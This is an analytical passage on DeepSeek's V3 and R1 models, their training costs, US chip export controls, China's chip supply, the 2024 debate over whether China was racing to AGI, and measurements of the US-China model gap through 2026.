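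Eva_B was right that the H800 had slow links but wrong that they set a hard limit. DeepSeek's engineers worked around them well enough to train a model with almost four times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The footnote treated a model's size as a single quantity, but a mixture-of-experts model can have far more parameters in total than it uses at once.

### What $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its training cost, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the hours its chips ran by $2, an assumed hourly rental price for an H800. It later calculated the cost of R1, which it built on V3, the same way.

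| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1: total, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

Divided among 2,048 chips, V3's total comes to 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two when the model processes the token, and four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about

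6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The figure from Zhao and colleagues, 250 billion operations per token, gives a slightly higher total of 3.7 × 10²⁴. Both totals are more than ten times the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. The chip-hours are also believable, because doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2,664,000 chip-hours requires each chip to average about 340 trillion per second, around a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

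The $5.6 million was the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of building data centres, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. Allen told Congress that it excludes post-training too, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 GPU hours for that. Those hours understate the computing involved, because V3's post-training transferred reasoning skills from a model in the R1 series, and R1's training took far more than 5,000 GPU hours.

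Such omissions are common. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, notes that developers often convert chip-hours into a single dollar figure, and describes work that such a figure can hide. At one stage, the model's developers trained four versions at the same time for 36 hours, on 256 chips each, to choose a setting. Another stage took days instead of hours because the cluster was unstable.

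DeepSeek's total spending was far higher than the widely cited training cost of $5.6 million. Allen cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that relied on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times as much, although High-Flyer, a hedge fund, also used some of the servers for trading.

Other single training runs are a fairer comparison for V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga 2026) cites Stanford estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1. V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4, but came out 21 months later. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that Allen cites, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third each year. Over 21 months, this alone would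 have cut the cost of training a model like GPT-4 to about a seventh. Allen therefore thinks that someone was bound to achieve DeepSeek's efficiency around then, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company did.

Eva_B's argument barely accounted for this trend. If the threefold rate holds and new methods spread between companies, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present results in about two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). The leader will have advanced by then, so the follower may still be behind, but it can keep producing models that would have been the world's best not long before.

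### R1 and answers that a computer can check

OpenAI pioneered reasoning models with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek had a first version of its own reasoning model, R1, only a couple of months later, according to Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*. Chinese companies had taken much longer to match earlier American models.

DeepSeek's method was simple enough for others to copy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with the basic version of V3 and, without showing it how to reason, gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. A program compared each mathematical answer with the correct one and ran each piece of code against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the right format.

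For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared them with one another. An answer with reward *r* received the score

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the model more likely to give the high-scoring answers and less likely to give the low-scoring ones, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method uses less computing power than a common alternative, which needs a second large model to estimate how good each answer is.

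Over 10,400 training steps, the experimental model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base version of V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on about 800,000 selected answers.

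R1 came out close to o1, as these scores from Guo and colleagues show.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
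| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 performed about equally on tasks with easily checked answers, but o1 was well ahead in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. It removed known test questions from its training data but could not rule out reworded copies of the older questions. The web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped DeepSeek.

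Neither outcome that Eva_B forecast occurred. R1 was not weak, and Beijing did not shut it down, although it was bound to break the censorship rules at times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier on the day R1 was released.

### The fall in share prices

According to Taboga, investors began to sell only on 24 January, after seeing the first usage figures and outside analyses. By the close on 27 January, Nvidia's shares had fallen 17.0%, an index of semiconductor companies 9.1%, and the wider American market only 1.5%. Allen put Nvidia's loss in value at more than $600 billion, and thought DeepSeek had received more attention than its technical achievement warranted.

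Investors were reacting to R1's cost more than to its ability. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for the preview version of o1. Investors reasoned that if a leading model was so cheap to train and run, the world would need fewer chips than Nvidia's share price implied. The share price movements fit this explanation, since Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, gained slightly. But Taboga warns that companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so the figures don't isolate DeepSeek's effect.

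Eva_B had treated computing power as almost the only thing that mattered, while some of the people who sold in the crash acted as if it was unimportant. The day after the crash, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that cheaper models might increase total demand for AI. Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not decline, so the sellers were wrong about demand, at least for the following 18 months.

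### Two readings of the export controls

Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, and there is good evidence that the first version did. According to Allen's government sources, American officials had expected the October 2022 rules to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a legal alternative. The fuses allowed Nvidia to do it much faster. Officials saw the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products of all kinds in China.

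Sheehan thought the controls had probably made DeepSeek more efficient, since Chinese companies had to be creative with the chips they had. Much of the work on V3 would have been unnecessary on H100s.

The export controls also failed to stop smuggling. Allen's industry sources told him that large operations were bringing banned H100s into China by early 2024. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to hide them, so its statement that it trained V3 on H800s needs some support. The analyst Ben Thompson found some in V3's design, because so many of its features make sense only on chips with slow links. DeepSeek could still have used H100s for other work.

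Defenders of the controls say DeepSeek succeeded before the controls could take effect. Sam Winter-Levy, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, noted that DeepSeek had bought most of its training chips while their sale was still legal, and that the controls had no real effect until October 2023. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls applied to them. At most four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many. DeepSeek was therefore a poor guide to what a Chinese start-up could do without such a stockpile.

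Liang called access to computing power DeepSeek's main obstacle. In a paper he co-wrote, Zhao and colleagues describe a network they designed to connect up to 16,384 chips. They installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is unusually direct evidence that the controls limited DeepSeek, and the company had little to gain by exaggerating in a technical paper on network design.

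The two readings are compatible. The controls did not stop a Chinese company from training a model close to the best, but they left it with less computing power than it wanted. Winter-Levy similarly distinguished the hope that controls could keep China from building any highly capable model, which DeepSeek had undermined, from the more modest aim of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and army. Eva_B had relied on the more ambitious aim. Eva_B's claim that China could no longer buy suitable chips was wrong at the time, as the footnote shows, but became closer to the truth a few months later.

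### China's supply of chips by late 2026

In early 2025 China's own chip production looked set to grow quickly. Allen reported that SMIC expected to process 50,000 wafers a month with 7-nanometre technology by the end of the year. If SMIC had used all of them for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could have made millions of the chips a year, but Huawei also needed this capacity for phones and other products. Some of SMIC's equipment came from other Chinese firms, which had bought it legally, supposedly to make less advanced chips. SMIC still had no access to the most advanced lithography machines, whose Dutch maker, ASML, had never been allowed to ship them to China.

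Huawei had also obtained a large number of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's, by ordering through shell companies. But customers often underused their Ascend chips because the software for them was much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei was working on this. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) assesses how well one of the company's large systems suited DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek was then running on H800s.

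These advances make Eva_B's forecast about domestic chips look much too confident. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he had become less worried about the lack of advanced chips and aimed for China to be more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. That was a promise from an interested party, and even if he keeps it, China will still depend on other countries for some of its semiconductor needs.

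American policy on chip sales to China kept changing. After the ban on the H800, Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 30,000 of them. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Later, Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged for China to get the much stronger H200. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

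On 17 November 2026, days after Huang resigned and a day after Washington issued new export rules, his interim successor, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported doubts about the future of the licensing agreement between the two governments. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips in its latest quarter and left Chinese data centres out of its next revenue forecast. Nvidia's sales of all products in China had averaged about $2.4 billion a quarter in the year before the H800 ban, so China was losing an important source of chips.

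China still had a small share of the world's computing power. In CFR's July 2026 podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider said that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much as China, which would give China about 8 or 9% of the total. He based this on his team's calculations, which covered chips and access to cloud services.

Schneider thought this ratio would matter more in the long run than the gap between the best models, because training a model takes far less computing power than running it for millions of users. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just provided an example. On 16 July it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came third on a widely used index of capability. So many people wanted to use K3 that Moonshot ran out of capacity and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, as Taboga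 describes. K3 also produced text at less than half the speed of the leading American models, although its size may explain that as much as any lack of chips. GLM-5.2, a less capable Chinese model, was more than twice as fast as those American models.

Chinese laboratories were still under pressure at the end of November, when Ahmed (2026) listed the export controls among their main difficulties in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. However, a chip shortage in China does less to limit the use of Chinese models abroad. As Schneider's host, Sebastian Mallaby, pointed out, American cloud companies can run a model like K3 on their own chips.

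## The late-2024 argument that there was no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI

The debate, which in 2023 was mostly about Chinese developers' capabilities, turned to China's intentions in late 2024 because an official American body had proposed a race. On 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project top priority in defence procurement. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

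The claim that China was racing came from one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, and was not in the recommendation itself. Helberg also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story of the same day, quotes him as saying, "China is racing towards AGI". He did not specify whether he meant the government, the companies or both.

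### What the commission had found

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, replied within hours in his newsletter, Obsolete. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them in the passages recommending that America race to build it. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's statement, and Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely wrote, "I'm not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI," but he asked why the commission would have left out solid evidence if it had any.

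A defender of Helberg would start with the commission's chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), which describes a large state effort. Chinese ministries planned to raise the country's total computing power from 197 to 300 quintillion operations per second between 2023 and 2025. By June 2024 the government had put about $6.2 billion into a programme to build data centres in the west of the country, where energy is cheap, and other investors had added more than $28 billion. If the latest round of the national chip fund was all new money, state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 came to almost $200 billion. The Party also created a central commission in 2023 to tighten its control of science policy.

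This is good evidence that Beijing wanted a strong AI industry and its own chips. However, the commission did not connect any of it to AGI, and data centres and chips have many other uses. Some of the chapter's evidence also suggests that the effort was not concentrated. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Baidu's Robin Li complained that having so many models wasted computing power. A government racing to AGI would probably have given that computing power to a few of the best developers.

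The commission also mostly agreed with the sceptics about the gap. It cited engineers and industry insiders who put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who put them at least two years behind. But it added that some analysts thought the best models from Baidu and Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, had caught up with GPT-4 by some measures. In a footnote, it drew on the 2023 Foreign Affairs article by Toner, Xiao and Ding. The commission was therefore proposing a race against a country that, by its own evidence, was behind and short of chips.

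Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people and would also surpass the best human minds at everything. A system that only equalled people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second. The wrong product name has no bearing on Beijing's intentions, but the inconsistent definition matters because nobody can tell whether China is racing to AGI without knowing what counts as AGI.

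The commissioners might have had evidence that Lovely could not see, because they had received classified briefings and could put what they learned into a classified annex. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI project, explained his reasoning to Axios in February 2025, and it did not depend on secret evidence. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and that they "shouldn't rely on the intelligence community" to warn them. He would probably have argued differently if he had seen proof of a Chinese AGI programme.

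### The 2017 plan and the missile gap

Lovely also examined the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which came out two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese Go player. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry by 2030, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion in 2024 money. He compared this with a commercial forecast of an $827 billion world market in 2030, including $224 billion in the United States and $155 billion in China. The target was less than a quarter of the forecast world market and only a little above the forecast for China. Lovely considered this an ordinary industrial policy goal, since some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person within a year.

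He left out the plan's other target, 10 trillion yuan for related industries, but that too is an ordinary economic goal. A bigger weakness is that the plan dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when few people anywhere expected AGI soon. If China's leaders had decided in 2023 to pursue AGI, the plan would not show it. Lovely did cite newer evidence, such as Xi Jinping's call for more dialogue on AI when he met Joe Biden in Peru that month. But he advised readers to treat it with some skepticism, because world leaders have reasons to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

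Lovely drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. By Lovely's account, the warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up, until new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when America had dozens. He saw a parallel in November 2024, when OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned of a "compute gap" with China.

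The comparison is a good warning that officials can use a guess about a rival to justify spending, but it fits the gap claim much better than the intent claim. The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, which reconnaissance could correct. Soviet leaders did want a large missile force, and by about 1970 theirs matched America's. An American who concluded in 1961 that the Soviets were not in an arms race would have been badly wrong. If AI followed the same history, China would be far behind but still racing.

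### Gwern's summary of Steve Hsu's trip

The most confident statement that China was not racing came from the writer Gwern, in a comment on Lovely's article that Lovely then added to the text. Gwern was summarising *Letter from Shanghai*, a podcast episode by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University and founder of several technology companies. In it, Hsu talked about three weeks he had spent in China around the time of the American election, when he met scientists, investors and technologists.

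Gwern argued that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an AI arms race. China's leaders, in this account, cared more about chips, Taiwan and the country's ageing population, and nobody would risk "spending a billion dollars on a single training run" without enthusiastic approval from the top. Gwern expected China to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the result and sell it more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD had done to Tesla.

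Hsu himself described more activity, including national plans for data centres and chips. In a later clarification, he said that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, and that Chinese officials would pursue obvious breakthroughs, including in AI, in a coordinated way. He agreed with Gwern that no one at the top of the government believed a technological singularity was approaching. But Gwern's phrase "no interest or investment" went further than what Hsu had observed.

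Gwern's comment combines a claim about the state, a claim about private companies and a forecast of how far China would lag. The claim that China had no state programme to build AGI first was the best supported. Hsu's talk of coordinated planning does not contradict it, because a government can plan to stay near the frontier without starting a crash programme. Still, a three-week trip is weak evidence. Investors and professors might well have noticed a huge public programme, but the few people who knew of a secret one were unlikely to tell a visiting American podcaster.

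The claim that nobody in China had the ambition was wrong when Gwern made it. In a July 2024 interview with 36Kr, a Chinese business news site, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek's goal was AGI. He also complained that Chinese companies had grown used to making money from applications of other people's inventions, and said he wanted China to contribute original research. That is close to the opposite of the BYD strategy. He also wasn't waiting for the Politburo's permission to spend, if SemiAnalysis was roughly right about what DeepSeek and High-Flyer had paid for servers.

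Even if Gwern was right about China's shortage of billion-dollar training runs, this was a poor guide to what Chinese companies could build, as V3's cheap training run soon showed. The shortage could have reflected a lack of ambition, a lack of chips or a cheaper training method, and Hsu's contacts could not tell Gwern which of these mattered most.

Gwern's forecast of the lag was inconsistent. In one passage China would catch up "a few years later", and in another America would have AGI a year or at most two before China. On 20 November, the day after Lovely's article appeared, DeepSeek released the early version of R1 that followed o1 so closely. The release was hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese companies were following at a leisurely pace. But it does not show how long China would take to copy a true AGI, so the forecast remains untested.

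Gwern's other argument does not depend on what Hsu saw. If America reached AGI a year before China, every rival would know that AGI was possible and have an urgent reason to build or steal it. Gwern asked what America would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten to bomb them, try to buy China off with a licence, or enjoy faster economic growth until the others caught up. In Gwern's view, people who wanted a race had not chosen among these options and might not be willing to carry out any that would work. This objection to the commission's proposal is stronger if China is only a few months behind, because America would have even less time to act.

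### Tegmark's suicide race

A month before the commission's report, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, published *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing. He attacked a strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called the "entente". Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly while denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it.

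Tegmark argued that if the West pursued this strategy, China would almost certainly do so too, and both sides would neglect safety in order to win. He thought AGI was much closer than any method of controlling it, so the winner would probably build a machine it could not control. He called this a suicide race because both sides would suffer disaster as soon as either one finished, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

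Some simple algebra shows why the other side's intentions matter so much here. Let *p* be the probability that the first AGI escapes control, and *L* the loss to both countries if it does. Let *W* be the gain to a country that builds AGI first and keeps control of it, and *D* the damage to a country whose rival does so. If neither builds AGI, both get zero. A country whose rival will stay out should build AGI only if

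(1 − *p*)*W* > *pL*.

If losing control would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good, *p* must be below about 1%. If the rival is certain to build AGI anyway, and *p* is the same whoever wins, both countries face the risk of disaster whatever the first country does. The first country then gains (1 − *p*)(*W* + *D*) by winning, which is positive unless loss of control is certain.

A country that believes its rival is racing can therefore justify racing at risks that would otherwise be absurd, which is why Helberg's claim was so important. Tegmark could answer that *p* is close to 1, which makes the gain from winning tiny, and that *p* isn't fixed, because racing makes both sides more careless. Both answers depend on his view that researchers are far from being able to control AGI, which Amodei disagreed with.

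Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, applied the same argument to the commission's proposal the day after it appeared. He did not dispute that China was racing, because his objection would hold either way. He also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. That was unfair to the recommendation, which did not mention control. A better criticism would have been that the commissioners proposed building AGI without discussing how to control it.

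As an alternative, Tegmark proposed that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, but could not build AGI until they could show that it was safe. Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* reports an interview at a Lisbon technology conference in November, in which Tegmark hoped that China would adopt such standards to stop Chinese companies causing harm. He based this hope on the shared danger of extinction and did not mention the Communist Party's hold on power.

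In another interview that month, Tegmark said that Beijing would have a reason not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist", because the Party wants to stay in control, according to CNBC's *China's AI balancing act*. As evidence, he cited a story Elon Musk had told him about warning Chinese officials in early 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Party. Tegmark said the officials reacted strongly and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

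The story is second-hand, and CNBC had no confirmation from Tesla or the Chinese foreign ministry when it published. Its ending also doesn't fit the record well. China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis before 2023. If Tegmark meant the draft rules of April 2023, they mainly dealt with what chatbots might write. He may instead have meant the final version of July, but regulators had just exempted research from it, which would be odd if they feared that researchers would build a superintelligence.

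Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gave CNBC the opposite forecast. She recalled that people had wrongly expected the Party to hold back the internet for fear of losing power. She thought China would try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology could do at home. Tegmark could reply that the Party learned to censor the internet, whereas nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. But if the Party's leaders believe they can control AGI, their wish to stay in power is a reason to build it.

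Tegmark's claims are also hard to reconcile with each other. He argues in his essay that an American race almost guarantees a Chinese one, but in the CNBC interview he says the Party has good reason to avoid AGI whatever America does. Both can be true only if the Party's fear of an American AGI would outweigh its fear of a Chinese one, and a government that fully accepted Tegmark's view of the danger would have little reason to respond by racing.

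### Official caution

Lovely and others cited statements in which Chinese officials seemed to take the dangers of AI seriously. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traced the origins of these statements. In September 2021 a committee advising the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi Jinping used almost the same words in October 2023, when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. A few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had also called for measures to prevent people from losing control of AI.

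In July 2024 the Party's leaders published the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Lovely quoted Sheehan as saying this was the clearest sign so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. In *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), China Media Project also judged that AI safety had moved quickly up the Party's agenda.

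Sheehan had a good reason for reading the clause this way, because the Party put it among threats to public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. The placement matters because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so officials who promise *anquan* may only be promising to protect secrets or censor politics. A later commentary in the *People's Daily* also called for research into "frontier safety technology". However, an official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but none of the extreme risks.

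Sheehan was more cautious about what this implied. The Bletchley Declaration imposed no new requirements, and China also signed it because its officials feared exclusion from international rule-making. He also wrote that China's leaders were "pushing hard to catch up in advanced AI" and worried at least as much about falling further behind America as about safety. Policy advisers often repeated an old Party line that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Lovely left out this part of Sheehan's view.

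Expressing caution about AI is weak evidence that someone is not racing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and all three companies kept trying to build AGI. The United States, like China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a year before the commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Chinese statements are, however, evidence against the claim that Beijing was indifferent to the danger, which some Americans gave as a reason to build AGI first.

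### What the Politburo said about AGI

Lovely did not discuss the most obvious evidence against the argument. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's leadership of about two dozen people, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. This term can mean AGI, in which case China's leaders had adopted OpenAI's goal five months after ChatGPT appeared, or only general-purpose AI, in which case they were endorsing models like ChatGPT.

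The context favours the weaker reading. The Politburo was discussing the economy, and the sentence came just after a passage on electric cars and charging points. In the same sentence, the Politburo also called for a good environment for innovation and attention to risks, but it set no date, budget or lead agency. Sheehan used similar English when he translated a phrase in the *People's Daily* commentary as "general-purpose large models".

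China's leaders could certainly have had the stronger meaning in mind, however. In 2021 Wen Gao, the only scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that AGI able to improve itself until it far surpassed people would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Yet at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, which one would not expect from an adviser to a crash programme. The Politburo's sentence shows that its members wanted China to be good at the new kind of AI, but it is too ambiguous to show that they wanted to reach AGI before America did.

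Liang's interview is much less ambiguous, but it is evidence about only one company. After DeepSeek's success, some analysts inferred the country's aim from the company's. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treated DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that China and the United States were racing to AGI, and called AGI a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and the national government. DeepSeek's models support the claim about DeepSeek, but they are poor evidence about the government, which did not found the company and, as far as anyone has shown, did not direct its research before R1.

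### Who had to prove what

Lovely argued that people who wanted an AGI race had to show that China was already in one. Kuiken thought the danger lay in waiting for such proof. Their disagreement depends partly on how much one can infer from a lack of evidence.

Suppose someone in November 2024 thought there was a 30% chance of a secret Chinese programme to reach AGI first. If a search for evidence would have missed a real programme 40% of the time, finding nothing should have lowered that estimate to about 15%. If it would have missed one 90% of the time, the estimate should have fallen only to about 28%.

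The commission's search for proof of a Chinese race was less thorough than it first appears. It heard 59 expert witnesses in 2024 and, given its reputation for hawkish proposals, would presumably have been glad to publish such proof. But AI was only one of four technologies in one chapter, and most of the discussion of AI was about chips, computing power, models and data. After DeepSeek's rise, CSET concluded that America and its allies had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI.

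A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need enormous numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, and outsiders would probably notice some of this. But a decision by a few leaders to aim for AGI might leave no public trace for years. The lack of evidence was therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that China had a crash programme in 2024, but it was little help in judging what Xi Jinping wanted.

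Helberg had made a positive claim about China to support an expensive and possibly dangerous policy, so it was reasonable to ask him for evidence. Lovely's reply was right about the public report, and his caveat meant that later discoveries would not prove him wrong. Gwern dropped the caveat and wrote "There is no race". The evidence available in 2024 could not establish that even for the Chinese government, and it was doubtful for at least one company.

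In Kuiken's view, America should start a crash programme whether or not anyone finds signs of a Chinese one. If so, Helberg's statement adds nothing to the case, and no discovery about China could count against the programme. Kuiken was right that China might surprise Americans, as R1 had just done, but R1 was a surprise about what a company could build, and his remedy was for a race between governments. If Tegmark was right that an American programme would provoke a Chinese one, Kuiken's remedy could also have started that race.

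Congress could have prepared for surprises in less drastic ways, such as paying for better monitoring of Chinese laboratories. Chinese AI could also pose a threat without AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC's own researchers, warned that open models and data from China's factories could give China an advantage even if controls on computing power for training succeeded.

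## How far Chinese models have trailed American ones, 2023 to 2026

Estimates of how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one vary widely. In their 2026 AI Index, Stanford University researchers called the gap "effectively closed", based on figures from March. On 1 May, CAISI, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Both had good data, but the Stanford figure came from people's votes on which answers they preferred, while CAISI counted how many hard tasks each model could complete.

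### Epoch AI's index

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This average appears to predate the models of 2026.

A Chinese model's lag in months is the time between its release and the date an American model first reached its score. This method rarely gives an exact figure. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. It narrowly beat GPT-5, then eight months old, but fell short of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier and scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore between five and eight months behind. Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include the scores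 of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. This does not prove that China's lag fell from seven months to four, because Alibaba keeps some of its strong models closed and American companies release some open-weight ones. Progress also comes in jumps, so an average gap in points does not convert neatly into an average lag in months. Epoch notes that eight points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

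Epoch also revises old scores, which can make progress look larger than it was. Between the two comparisons, the score for DeepSeek's V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 without any change to the model. GPT-5.2's rose from 152.0 to 153.7, so the gap between them hardly changed. But taking V3.2's score from the first comparison and K2.6's from the second would overstate China's progress by almost two points.

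### What Stanford's 2.7% measures

The Stanford figure uses ratings from Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points. On this scale, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

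1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

The American model would therefore win about 56% of votes between the two. That is a small lead, which most users would never notice.

The widely quoted 2.7% is the 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464. It is much less meaningful than the win rate because only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes, so the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. In both cases, the American model would still win 56% of the time.

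Votes also tend to make models look alike. Many people ask for an email, a summary or an explanation, which any good model can write, and few voters can spot a subtle error in a long proof or program. Style can sway them too. "Effectively closed" therefore fairly described how much people liked the answers, but it was a poor guide to which model could finish difficult work.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

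CAISI (2026) tested that more directly by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The table also includes GLM-5.2, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu).

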